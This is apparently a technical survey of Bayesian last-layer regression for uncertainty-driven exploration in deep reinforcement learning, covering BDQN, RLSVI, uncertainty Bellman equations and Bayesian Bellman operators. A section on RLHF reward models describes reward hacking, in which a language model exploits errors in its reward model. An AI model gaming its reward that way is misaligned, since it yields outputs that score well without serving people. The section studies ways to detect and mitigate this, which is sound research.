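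The agent also takes 250 gradient steps between draws. If a draw overvalues some action at replayed states, those steps push its value back down, and the optimism that should have led the agent to try the action fades. According to the paper, drawing too often makes the gradient noisy and wastes the network's capacity on features that must suit many different last layers, while drawing too rarely loses the randomized exploration. For problems with short episodes, the paper suggests keeping two sets of weights, one for acting and one for training the features, though this made little difference on the game Assault.

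The released code apparently departs from the published formula. Schwartz (2025) rebuilt the agent for a bachelor's thesis, *Uncertainty Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, and reports that the original code uses σ where the formula has σ², for both the prior and the noise, and then multiplies Σ by the prior's σ. The first difference may be only notational, because the original paper calls σ a variance. The extra multiplication is a real change, and at the paper's prior setting of 0.001 it would shrink every standard deviation by a factor of about 32.

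Schwartz also describes a forgetting factor α, which the paper's pseudocode lacks. At each update the agent keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old total ΦᵀΦ and adds the new batch. The total settles at about 1/α batches' worth of data, which is 100 batches at α = 0.01 and 1.1 at α = 0.9. Where data outweigh the prior, standard deviations are about 9.5 times as large at α = 0.9 as at α = 0.01. At α = 0.01 the total can also include the same transition many times, since every batch comes from the same buffer, and Σ then reflects more evidence than the agent has.

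### The Atari results

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar ran BDQN and their own implementation of double DQN on 15 Atari games, for 5 million (Pong) to 100 million steps. They report that BDQN improved the score by a median of 300 percent. The table shows seven of the games. Its last column gives scores from the original double DQN paper, after 200 million steps and with almost no random actions.

| Game | Steps (millions) | BDQN | Double DQN, same steps | Double DQN, original paper |
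|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 100 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Amidar | 100 | 5,520 | 990 | 700 |
| Atlantis | 40 | 3,240,000 | 39,700 | 64,760 |
| Bank Heist | 40 | 720 | 340 | 720 |
| Chopper Command | 40 | 72,500 | 500 | 4,600 |
| Demon Attack | 40 | 11,100 | 3,800 | 9,700 |
| Pong | 5 | 21 | 18.8 | 21 |

The 300 percent figure is the ratio of BDQN's score to the baseline's. In the median game the ratio is 292 percent, which is a gain of 192 percent. The paper's largest figure, about 80,000 percent on Atlantis, seems to be an error, because the scores in the table give about 8,200 percent.

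Against the original paper's scores, the median ratio is 178 percent. This is still a good result, since BDQN reached its scores in at most half as many steps, but the choice of baseline clearly matters. The BDQN experiments averaged scores over 100 consecutive episodes during learning and had no separate evaluation phase, because they were meant to measure regret. This protocol lowers double DQN's scores for as long as it explores by taking random actions. In Pong, double DQN scored 18.8 during learning and 21 once ε was set close to zero.

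On Atlantis, BDQN's score jumped to about 3 million after some 20 million steps, and the jump recurred in each of several more runs. The plateau at 3 million was traced to a limit on episode length in the software. Without the limit BDQN scored 62 million, so the score depends heavily on how long an episode is allowed to run.

Besides exploring differently, BDQN trained its features with a learning rate of 0.0025, ten times that of the original double DQN. At the higher rate, double DQN learned as fast as BDQN at first and then deteriorated. Computing the last layer by regression may therefore have made faster training stable, which would raise scores even without any benefit from uncertainty. Separating the two effects would require running the same agent with the mean weights in place of the draws. The BDQN paper's evidence on this point is a comparison with an earlier method that fits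 the last layer by least squares and explores with ε-greedy. BDQN did much better, but the papers on the two methods have only one game in common.

The results table in "Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks" also lists published scores for several other exploration methods, including bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value functions in parallel. BDQN scores higher than bootstrapped DQN on ten of the 15 games. The paper states that the table is not meant to compare methods, because implementations differ in ways that published papers don't describe. It also reports that its own attempts to reproduce some of these agents did no better than random play.

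The 15 games also leave out Montezuma's Revenge, the usual test of hard exploration. On the 20 × 20 deep sea, Schwartz trained agents for a million steps (50,000 episodes). An ε-greedy DQN never found the treasure. BDQN with its best settings found it 16.4 times on average, but its value estimates did not converge to the right values. Random moves would find the treasure about once in a million episodes, so BDQN explores better than chance, but Thompson sampling with a suitable posterior should need only around 40 episodes. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* reports a worse result at the same size, where BDQN had a regret of 9,959, the same as plain DQN.

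### Cost, tuning and reuse

If the evidence on exploration is this mixed, convenience probably explains much of the method's popularity. BDQN adds little computation to double DQN. According to the BDQN paper, double DQN passes 800,000 states forward through the network and 800,000 backward in every 100,000 steps of play. BDQN passes 900,000 forward and 800,000 backward, and each backward pass takes slightly less computation because it skips the last layer.

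Most of the extra computation in a BDQN posterior update comes from 100,000 additional forward passes. Inverting a 512 × 512 matrix for each of up to 18 actions takes about 2.4 billion multiplications, and computing ΦᵀΦ from 100,000 feature vectors takes about 26 billion. The network's own passes take more than 10 trillion over the same period, so the regression adds well under one percent. Bootstrapped DQN's extra computation, by contrast, grows with the number of value functions it trains. The BDQN figures depend on updating the posterior only once every 100,000 steps, although φ keeps changing between updates.

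A less obvious drawback is that BDQN's last layer is trained on 100,000 transitions in the time double DQN's is trained on 800,000. The paper reports this ratio as 16, but its own numbers give 8.

"Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks" also presents the method as easy to tune, with a search that took less than two days of computing time. The search used a DQN already trained on Assault, with its last layer removed, and covered a few values of the prior scale, the noise scale and the batch size on top of the remaining features. The chosen prior scale was 0.001 and the chosen noise scale was 1. This shows that the method is easy to add to an existing network, but not that the settings carry over to other problems.

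Schwartz's results suggest that BDQN's settings may not carry over from one task to another. He counts six settings for BDQN's last layer and three for ε-greedy, and the forgetting factor α mattered most. The best α was 0.01 on a small deep sea, on Cart Pole (a pole-balancing task) and on a bandit version of digit recognition, but 0.9 on the 20 × 20 deep sea. BDQN never stopped exploring in any of these tests, and on the largest grid about half its actions differed from the greedy action under its mean weights. Its final accuracy on the digit task was about 50 percent, slightly below the 52 percent of the best ε-greedy agents. These experiments were small, with five random seeds per setting, and BDQN received more tuning than DQN.

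Another advantage is that the architecture stays the same. A DQN already ends in a linear layer, so a developer can change how that layer learns and leave the rest of the code alone. The regression can also go on top of a pretrained network for any task with a linear output. The approach had proved robust and easy to tune in the bandit benchmark from which Harrison and colleagues took baseline figures, and this probably encouraged people to try it elsewhere.

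### Guarantees when the features are known

Regret bounds are another reason to use linear value functions. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar prove them for two idealized algorithms. LinPSRL draws weights from the posterior at the start of each episode and acts on them throughout. LinUCB acts on the most optimistic weights within a confidence set. For both, the bound on regret after T episodes grows as d√T, where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the episode length. Average regret per episode therefore goes to zero, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

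The proofs assume that:

- Q⋆ is exactly linear in a feature vector φ(s,a) that the agent knows in advance, with a separate weight vector for each of the H time steps
- the noise in the rewards and transitions has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's
- features and weights are bounded, and expected rewards and returns lie between 0 and 1
- the data cover the features of the optimal actions well enough

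The last assumption is that the sum of φ⋆ᵀΣφ⋆ over all the states the agent has visited stays below a constant ρ², however many episodes pass. Here φ⋆ is the feature vector of the optimal action in a state, whether or not the agent chose that action, and Σ is the inverse of ΦᵀΦ + λI, computed from the actions the agent did choose.

If the agent always acts optimally, the sum can't exceed d. But suppose, as in the running example, that the agent keeps choosing an action with features (1,0) when the optimal one has features (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1, the sum is 6.1 after nine visits and about 64 after a hundred, and it keeps growing. According to the paper, the condition holds automatically if Q⋆ is bounded away from zero, but that doesn't seem to be enough here. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the two actions have values of 0.5 and 0.7, both bounded away from zero, and the sum still grows.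 An optimistic agent would eventually stop choosing (1,0), but the proof partly assumes this, and a proof of efficient exploration should establish it.

The factor for episode length contains products of ρ over successive time steps. If γρ = 2 at every step and H = 20, the factor exceeds a million, which is about the number of episodes that random moves need in a deep sea of that depth. Regret can't exceed T when returns lie between 0 and 1, so in this case the bound is uninformative until more than a trillion episodes have passed. ρ can also be larger, since even an agent that always acted optimally could have a ρ close to √d, about 23 for 512 features. The paper acknowledges that its bounds depend badly on H and leaves tighter ones to future work.

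Osband and colleagues prove a better bound for randomized least-squares value iteration, of order √(H³SAT) after T time steps with S states and A actions. It matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But their proof covers only one-hot features, with one for each state-action pair. For features that generalize, they report experiments in which the agent again receives the features in advance.

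None of these theorems covers BDQN, which learns φ from the same data as the posterior, uses one weight vector per action for all time steps, and computes labels from its own estimates. The guarantees support using Thompson sampling on a linear problem, but they don't show that a trained network's features make the problem linear.

### Caution in offline learning

An agent that learns from fixed data should subtract a penalty for uncertainty from its value estimates, and a last-layer posterior can provide that penalty. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) builds an offline learning method on this idea. The paper shows that the spread of values under a Bayesian last layer recovers a penalty proportional to √(φᵀΣφ), which was already known to be efficient in theory. The result requires a linear Markov decision process, in which the rewards and transition probabilities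 are linear in known features. This assumption is stronger than a linear Q⋆ because it makes every policy's value function linear in those features.

In the practical algorithm, Yu and colleagues fit a Gaussian over the last-layer weights with a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between weights, and train a small ensemble of such networks. An extra loss term pushes the sampled value functions apart at actions that the learned policy would choose but the data may not contain. They report competitive scores with fewer networks than the 10 to 50 that earlier ensemble methods needed. The Bayesian last layer thus allows a smaller ensemble, but they did not rely on a single network's regression posterior alone.

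Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar also suggest that, for safety, an agent could avoid the action with the larger variance when two actions have the same mean. They describe the posterior as a distribution over the discounted return, but φᵀΣφ measures uncertainty about the *expected* return. An action that the agent has tried thousands of times can have a very small φᵀΣφ and still lead to disaster one time in ten.

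### Reward models for language models

Recent work applies the same regression to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The language model may exploit errors in the reward model (reward hacking), so knowing where the scores are unreliable is useful.

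A reward model often has the right form already. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that many modern reward models are a linear layer on top of a pretrained language model. The reward is then r = θᵀz, where z is the vector that the language model computes for a prompt and a response. The usual model of the comparison is

P(first response wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀΔ)), Δ = z₁ − z₂

This probability is not Gaussian in θ, so the posterior has no exact closed form. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the best-fitting θ, with a covariance matrix equal to the inverse of

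H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the comparisons and pᵢ is the predicted probability for comparison i. It has the same structure as the regression formula, with differences of feature vectors in place of the vectors themselves. One change is that the covariance now depends on the labels, through pᵢ, and a comparison whose outcome the model finds obvious adds almost nothing.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this Bayesian linear head with three alternatives: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of z, an ensemble of eight lightweight adapters that change the whole language model, and random dropout. It leaves out the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), as some earlier work did, so that updates take less computation. The factor is at most 1/4, so without it each comparison counts at least four times as much, and standard deviations in well-covered directions fall by at least half. A separate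 multiplier then sets the width of the error bars.

The methods were trained on preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on a separate benchmark. The score used to rank them rewards confident correct choices and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for tuning.

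The result depended strongly on which model produced z. The linear head did well when the underlying model had already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. With a general-purpose language model, it did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also adjust the underlying model. Building on a pretrained network therefore relies on the network's features already suiting the task. *RewardUQ* measures the quality of the uncertainty estimates, not what happens when a language model trains against them.

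The linear structure also allows a more precise comparison of responses. *RewardUQ* gives each response its own interval and calls a prediction confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. But two responses to the same prompt may share much of z, and comparisons provide no information about the shared part because it cancels in Δ. Suppose H⁻¹ = diag(1, 0.1) and the responses have vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Each reward has a standard deviation of 1.01, but the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.32, so the separate intervals can overlap even when the preference is well supported.

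*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures a response's advantage, which is its reward relative to a baseline h̄, and calculates how far the last layer would have to move to change the advantage's sign. If every direction of change is equally plausible, this distance is the advantage divided by the length of h − h̄, where h is the response's feature vector. The Laplace posterior replaces this length with the standard deviation √((h − h̄)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h̄)), so directions that the comparisons already constrain count for less. The paper handles errors in the features in a separate calculation.

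Other work uses similar ideas without a full posterior. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) assumes a fixed encoder and a linear reward, and defines a confidence set around the learned weights. It measures distance in that set with the feature covariance of responses from supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which the model imitates example answers. The theory in *From Curiosity to Caution* assumes that the true reward depends only on certain directions in feature space and that the learned reward errs only in the others. Penalizing unfamiliar directions is then exactly the right correction, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption.

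One can also use the uncertainty to decide which comparisons to ask people for. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested this with a small language model, Pythia-70M, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Their agent samples from the posterior over the reward model's final layer, about 512 weights, to choose a promising response. It then chooses a rival that is strong, hard to predict, or a mixture of the two. Another reward model stood in for the human judges.

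With 1,400 comparisons, the best version predicted 59.7 percent of preferences correctly, against 56.1 percent for pairs chosen at random, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 percent, from a single run. Chance is 50 percent, and the random baseline got worse with more data, so the results are quite noisy. In the larger test, the best version drew its first response from the posterior but chose the rival response only for its strength, ignoring how uncertain the comparison was. Cercola and colleagues also retrained the last two layers of the network, about 6 million weights, so the posterior covered roughly one in 12,000 of the weights being trained.

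Last-layer Bayesian regression suits reward models better than Q-networks in one respect. A person or another model labels each pair of responses after seeing both in full, whereas BDQN's regression has to use bootstrapped targets.

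## Uncertainty about later rewards, which the regression targets leave out

A bootstrapped target contains the network's own estimate of the next state's value, but Bayesian regression treats the target as a noisy measurement. The formula for Σ has no term for the error in that estimate, so an agent can assign very little uncertainty to a value it calculated from an unreliable estimate.

### Ninety-nine copies of one guess

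In an example with two states, s1 and s2, one-hot features, σ_p = σ_n = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent is estimating the value of a fixed policy. It has taken the policy's action 99 times in s1 and arrived in s2 every time. In s2 it has taken the policy's action only once, after which the episode ended. On its other visits to s2 it took other actions.

With one-hot features, the regression variance is 1/(n + 1) after n visits, so it is 0.5 at s2 and 0.01 at s1. But Q(s1) is the mean reward for leaving s1 plus 0.9 Q(s2). An error in Q(s2) carries over to Q(s1) at 0.9 times its size, which multiplies its variance by 0.81. If the two errors are independent, then

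Var[Q(s1)] = 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.415

The correct standard deviation is 0.64, and the regression gives 0.10.

The mistake is in the assumption that the labels have independent noise. All 99 labels at s1 contain the same estimate of Q(s2), so they share one error, and averaging them doesn't reduce it. After 9,999 visits to s1, the regression variance would be 0.0001 and the correct one 0.405. Only visits to s2 can bring the uncertainty down:

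| Visits to s2 with the policy's action | Regression variance at s1 | Variance with s2 included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.415 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.018 |

The size of the standard deviation affects which action the agent takes. Suppose the agent knows the exact value of a second action in s1, and that value is 0.5 higher than its estimate for the route through s2. With a standard deviation of 0.10, an agent using Thompson sampling chooses the route through s2 in about one draw in 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 0.64, it does so in 22 percent of draws.

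To avoid guesses in the labels, the agent could use complete observed returns. But only one of the 99 episodes continued with the policy's action at s2, so the agent would have one label instead of 99. Bootstrapping makes the other 98 transitions usable, but the labels then share an error.

This problem is especially awkward in BDQN, because its labels use posterior means for the next value. BDQN picks the next action using a random draw, and if the feature map and its target copy agree, that action's mean can never exceed the highest mean. Uncertainty at s2 can therefore lower the label at s1 but can't raise it. But to explore, an agent needs some draws in which s1 looks better than its current estimate.

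### Sampling backwards from the last step

Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), the linear method that BDQN extends, does have random regression targets, because it computes each time step's targets from the weights it has just sampled for the next step.

In the example, suppose the single label at s2 was 1, so that Q(s2) has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The agent draws 1.2, about one standard deviation above the mean. If leaving s1 gives no reward, every label at s1 becomes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The regression shrinks this to 1.07, and the agent adds noise with a variance of 0.01. If the agent drew a low value at s2 in another episode, the value of s1 would be low too.

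Over many draws, the variance at s1 is

0.01 + 0.99² × 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.407

This calculation uses the fixed policy's action at s2, whereas RLSVI would take a maximum over actions. The small difference from 0.415 comes from the prior, which acts like one extra visit to s1 with a label of zero. This extra visit multiplies the average label by 99/100, and so multiplies the part of the variance that comes from s2 by 0.98.

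In their 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues describe an equivalent method that needs no covariance matrix. The agent adds independent noise from N(0, σ_n²) to every label, draws a random weight vector ŵ from the prior, and fits ridge regression with the penalty centred on ŵ instead of zero. The solution is

w = Σ(Φᵀ(y + z)/σ_n² + ŵ/σ_p²)

where z contains the added noise. Its mean is the posterior mean m. Its covariance is Σ(ΦᵀΦ/σ_n² + I/σ_p²)Σ, and because the matrix in the middle is Σ⁻¹, this equals Σ. At s2 the formula gives half the sum of the label, one noise term and one prior draw, so the variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, as before. For a linear model, fitting randomly disturbed data is therefore the same as drawing from the posterior. Since the method only needs a way to fit data, it also suits networks for which no exact posterior exists.

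The same paper traces how this noise spreads in a problem with four states and two actions, "up" and "down". The agent has almost unlimited data on everything except "down" in state 4, which it has tried once. Looking one step ahead, only that value is uncertain. Looking two steps ahead, "up" in state 4 and "down" in state 3 also become uncertain, because either can lead to state 4. Each further step of lookahead makes more states uncertain, with less variance in those that are less likely to lead to state 4. For the well-known actions, the added noise averages out, so their sampled values vary only through the labels.

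The 2014 version of RLSVI keeps separate weights and data for each time step. If the environment works the same way at every step, the agent can pool its data across steps, but it must then use the same noise each time it recomputes the values. Osband and colleagues point out that with fresh noise in each pass, the agent would be optimistic about an action in one pass and pessimistic in the next, and the two would partly cancel.

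Suppose a state has one action, which leads back to the same state, and the agent's estimate of the mean reward has variance v. At γ = 0.99, the value is 100 times the mean reward, so its variance is 10,000v. Reusing the same noise at every step gives this variance. Drawing fresh noise at each step gives v(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), or about 50v, so the standard deviation is about 14 times too small.

RLSVI samples from a Gaussian at every step, but the resulting values are not Gaussian because each label contains a maximum over actions. They also aren't draws from the exact posterior. Osband and colleagues say the method doesn't maintain a belief distribution or combine information as a coherent Bayesian method would. Their regret proof relies on the samples being optimistic enough. For rewards between −1 and 0 and episodes of H steps, the 2014 version requires a noise scale σ_n above √(H² + 1),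 because the noise has to cover uncertainty about where the agent will go as well as about the reward. For episodes of 20 steps, σ_n must exceed 20, whereas BDQN used a noise scale of 1 on Atari.

A deep Q-network can't follow the procedure directly, because it has one set of last-layer weights for all time steps and no final step to start from. Σ doesn't depend on the labels, so with fixed features an agent could compute it once and reuse it for any number of sampled label sets. The difficulty is that the agent must repeatedly compute each sampled value function's labels from that function itself, while the network is still learning.

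For small problems, *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) gives a version that learns from one transition at a time. The agent draws a value for each action from a Gaussian whose variance depends on the visit count, and takes the action with the highest draw. It then builds a one-step target from the observed reward and its estimates for the next state. It also keeps running totals of the next-state part of each target and of the square of that part, to track how much the later value has varied.

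Diaz-Bone and colleagues found a further problem when they used sampled value functions to compute a neural network's targets. Their network takes a random index as an additional input, and each index gives a different plausible value function. Each value function is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random function that represents the prior. The fixed function appears in both the prediction and the label, where its value at the next state is treated as part of the reward. The trained network then has to fit a random signal unrelated to the task, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting errors.

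Their remedy is to train three networks separately. The first learns values from the rewards alone by ordinary bootstrapping. The second learns to cancel the random function where there are data, and the third learns how much of the random function remains uncancelled at later states. This keeps the random function's noise out of the value estimate while still passing uncertainty from later states back to earlier ones.

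### Adding variances along the path

Instead of sampling, O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate the variance with a recursion of its own. They assume a posterior over the mean reward μ(s,a) and the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a). Every draw of these quantities defines a complete environment in which a fixed policy π has some Q-function, so the posterior over environments implies one over Q. Their uncertainty Bellman equation is

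u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) E[P(s′|s,a)] u(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over next states and actions, and u is zero after the last step. The local uncertainty ν covers what the agent doesn't know about the current step:

ν(s,a) = Var[μ(s,a)] + Q_max² Σ Var[P(s′|s,a)] / E[P(s′|s,a)]

They prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that u(s,a) is at least as large as the posterior variance of Q(s,a) everywhere. The theorem assumes that

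- the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode
- mean rewards lie in a known interval from −R_max to R_max, so that no value exceeds Q_max = H·R_max over H steps
- the policy is fixed

With discounting, the second term is multiplied by γ². In the s1 and s2 example, where only the rewards are uncertain, the equation gives 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.415, which is not an overestimate.

One can satisfy the first assumption formally by replacing every state with H copies, one for each time step. This helps only if the copies are separate unknowns. In the loop above, they all share a single unknown reward, so their errors are identical and don't average out. Applied to the loop, the recursion gives v/(1 − γ²), which is again about 50v, while the true variance is 10,000v. Most deep reinforcement learning agents pool their data across time steps, so they lose the guarantee of an upper bound.

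Many exploration methods instead add a bonus to each reward, in proportion to the standard deviation at that step, and let ordinary value learning add up the bonuses. O'Donoghue and colleagues show why this overstates uncertainty. One action gives a single reward with variance σ². Another starts a chain of H steps, each giving an independent reward with variance σ²/H. After n tries of each, the total reward is equally uncertain for both, with variance σ²/n. The bonuses along the chain, however, sum to

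H × σ/√(Hn) = σ√(H/n)

which is √H times the true standard deviation. The agent has to try the chain H times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses match. They tested this with H = 10, where the single reward was in fact better by 1. An agent that added variances found this out quickly, and the agent with summed bonuses took much longer and had much higher regret.

The factor √H applies when all steps contribute equally and their errors are independent. In the s1 and s2 example, adding standard deviations gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.74, only 14 percent too high, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from s2. In the loop, where every step repeats the same error, adding standard deviations is exactly right. Neither adding standard deviations nor adding variances is correct in general, since the right rule depends on how the errors are related.

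### The Atari results

For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues took φᵀΣφ from the last layer as the local uncertainty, leaving aside any uncertainty about φ. A separate output of the network learns u by bootstrapping:

y = φ(s)ᵀΣ_a φ(s) + γ²u(s′,a′)

The uncertainty output has its own hidden layer of 512 units, and its gradients don't reach the layers that compute φ, so learning the uncertainty can't disturb the value estimates. To choose an action, the agent adds independent noise with standard deviation β√u to each action's value estimate and takes the action with the highest result. This replaces DQN's ε-greedy rule. The rest of the algorithm is the same, and it ran only about 10 percent slower than DQN.

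The one-step version uses the label above, which moves uncertainty back one state per update. The n-step version first adds up local uncertainties over 150 steps, so uncertainty about a state reaches much earlier states in a single update. Both use ordinary one-step targets for the Q-values. Another agent received √(φᵀΣφ) as a bonus reward, as in the methods that add standard deviations, and kept ε-greedy exploration because it needed some random actions to do well. The table gives scores as a percentage of an expert human's on 57 games, after 200 million frames.

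| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level | Games with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 689 | 21 | 1 |
| DQN with bonus reward | 77 | 473 | 24 | 7 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step | 95 | 776 | 26 | 14 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, n-step | 126 | 440 | 35 | 32 |

Three games were ties. The median is the better summary, because Atlantis alone dominates the mean. On Montezuma's Revenge, the one-step agent learned to collect about 500 points, enough to pick up the first key and leave the first room. No other one-step method had learned anything useful on that game at the time. The n-step agent reached about 3,000 points with 500 million frames.

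This is better evidence for last-layer uncertainty than BDQN's, since it covers almost four times as many games and every agent used the same base implementation. The gain from one step to 150 also suggests that propagating uncertainty back is useful, because the two versions differ in little else. The comparison with the bonus agent is harder to interpret, because that agent not only adds up uncertainty differently but also uses ε-greedy and lets the bonus alter its value estimates. None of the four agents samples from φᵀΣφ without propagation, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from propagation and how much from Thompson sampling.

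The theorem doesn't explain the scores either, because Atari games revisit states, the policy changes throughout training, and the agent neither knows the local uncertainty exactly nor solves the equation exactly. O'Donoghue and colleagues place the algorithm "firmly in the territory of heuristic". The algorithm also omits the Q_max² term from the local uncertainty and uses a tuned β instead. The theoretical term would have been far too large to use. With two possible next states, rewards between −1 and 1 and episodes of 20 steps, the theoretical bound on the transition part after 100 visits is 800/100 = 8, while the reward part is about 0.01.

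### An equation for the exact variance

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives an equation whose solution is the posterior variance itself, which makes it possible to measure how much the upper bound overstates the variance when the bound's assumptions hold. The paper compares this solution with an upper bound from 2020 that was already tighter than the original.

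A small example that matches the figures in their paper shows the difference. An agent receives a reward of 100 if two gambles in a row succeed. The first gamble succeeds with probability 0.6 or 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4 or 0.5, and all four combinations are equally likely. The value at the start is 24, 30, 28 or 35, with a variance of 15.7. The 2020 equation gives 21.3, about 36 percent too high. The original equation gives about 176, even with Q_max set to 100, the largest possible return.

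The 36 percent arises because the 2020 equation gives the variance of the later value too much weight. After the first gamble succeeds, the value is 40 or 50, with a variance of 25. The equation multiplies this variance by 0.65, the average probability that the agent gets that far. But multiplying a random quantity by a probability multiplies its variance by the square of the probability, which averages 0.425 here.

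The gap can be much larger. If an action leads to each of 100 next states with equal probability, and their values have independent errors with variance 1, the average of those values has a variance of only 0.01, but the upper bound propagates a variance of 1.

The new equation, for the value V of a state under a fixed policy, is

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σ π(a|s) p̄(s′|s,a) U(s′)

u(s) = Var_p̄[V̄(s′)] − E_p[Var_p[V_p(s′)]]

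Here p is a transition model drawn from the posterior, V_p is the value function under that model, and p̄ and V̄ are the averages of p and V_p. The first term of u(s) is the spread of the next state's value under the average model, which reflects both uncertainty about the model and randomness in the transitions. The second is the average spread due to that randomness alone. Their difference, u(s), can be negative. At the start of the example it is −0.6, compared with about +5 in the 2020 equation. The negative value corrects for the factor of 0.65, which is still in the recursion.

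Luis and colleagues assume that states don't repeat, and that what the agent learns about one state and action tells it nothing about the transitions of any other. They also show that the 2020 bound is already exact if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, as in the s1 and s2 example, so the new equation helps mainly where transitions are random.

The exact equation helped in small problems. On deep-sea grids, an optimistic agent using it had lower total regret than both the same agent with the 2020 bound and Thompson sampling over complete environment models, and its learning time grew most slowly with grid size. The agent also did best in a seven-room maze where it could revisit states, which violates the equation's assumptions. Negative local terms could have produced negative variances in the maze, so the method raises them to zero.

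The method loses most of its exactness in larger problems. The equation needs a posterior over transition probabilities, which last-layer regression doesn't provide, so Luis and colleagues trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict next states and rewards. The local uncertainties from the theory were often around 0.001, too small to train a network on reliably, so they used the disagreement among an ensemble of value networks instead, which again gives an upper bound. For deep networks, even the better-founded equation is currently only approximated, and the methods differ mainly in how crude their approximations are.

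### A posterior over Bellman operators

All of these methods add the missing uncertainty to the regression's variance. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argue in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that the regression actually infers a posterior over Bellman operators, not value functions.

The Bellman operator B takes any function Q̂ and returns the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state according to Q̂:

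B[Q̂](s,a) = E[r + γQ̂(s′,a′)]

The true Q-function is the one that the Bellman operator B leaves unchanged. A bootstrapped label r + γQ̂(s′,a′) uses a Q̂ that stays fixed while the agent fits the labels, so its average is B[Q̂](s,a), whether or not Q̂ is close to the truth. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over whatever the labels measure, so the regression gives a posterior over B[Q̂]. It would give a posterior over the true Q-function only if the labels were samples of the true return.

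Both premises are hard to dispute, and they explain the variance of 0.01 in the example. That is the correct variance for the expected reward for leaving s1 plus 0.9 times the current estimate at s2, but not for Q(s1).

Fellows and colleagues also conclude that, because the posterior depends on Q̂, a method that ignores this dependence when it updates Q̂ leaves terms out of the gradient. Its updates then don't minimize any objective and may not converge. Fellows and colleagues propose looking for a Q̂ that equals the posterior mean of its own Bellman update, and they derive convergent algorithms for this. They also show that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true Bellman operator, or on the closest one that the model can represent. The proof assumes that the model and its parameters are suitably bounded, that a single set of parameters fits best, and that states come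 independently from a buffer or from a well-behaved Markov chain.

This result concerns the limit of unlimited data, when no uncertainty is left, but an exploring agent needs the right variance much earlier. A later paper, *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023), shows that an agent without an explicit model of the environment can in principle explore optimally, given its prior, if it uses the posterior over Bellman operators. But its Q-function must then take the agent's whole history as input, because what the agent can learn from an action depends on what it already knows.

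Van der Vaart (2026), in *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replies that one can work directly with distributions over Q-functions. The agent draws a Q-function from the current distribution, applies the Bellman update estimated from the data, and adds independent noise for the local uncertainty. The results form a new distribution, and the agent repeats the process. Van der Vaart proves that each round shrinks the distance between any two starting distributions by a factor of γ. For any fixed dataset, however small, the process therefore converges to the same distribution from any starting distribution. When the policy is fixed and the noise averages zero, the mean of this limit is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation. The formula for the limit's covariance gives 0.415 in the s1 and s2 example.

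The proof shows that a limit exists, but the limit need not be the posterior over Q. Because the noise is new in every round, the loop again gives about 50v instead of 10,000v. The view of Fellows and colleagues suggests a way around this. Each draw from the posterior over Bellman operators represents one possible environment, and the operator's fixed point is the Q-function of that environment. Drawing one operator and applying it until the values converge gives the full 10,000v in the loop. Reusing the noise in RLSVI does this, because one set of perturbed data defines one operator.

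*Epistemic Bellman Operators*, by Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, names BDQN among the algorithms that alternate between computing a posterior and copying it into the targets. BDQN fits this description only loosely, because its targets use the posterior mean rather than the full posterior, so they don't pass uncertainty from one round to the next.

In methods that do put samples in the targets, the maximum over actions also makes the mean of the limiting distribution too high, as it does in ordinary Q-learning. Van der Vaart found that this overestimate grew in proportion to the local noise in a randomly generated problem with 30 states and five actions. Applying the double DQN correction to two independently drawn Q-functions removed the bias in the experiment. Van der Vaart conjectures that the modified process also has a unique limit, but hasn't proved it.

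The local term relies on the regression's assumption that the difference between a prediction and its label follows a Gaussian distribution. Van der Vaart used statistical tests to check this assumption in deep Q-learning, and it failed on every benchmark. So even the 0.01 in the example, which is correct if the noise is Gaussian with the assumed variance, would be only approximate in a real task.

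## Correlated uncertainty across states

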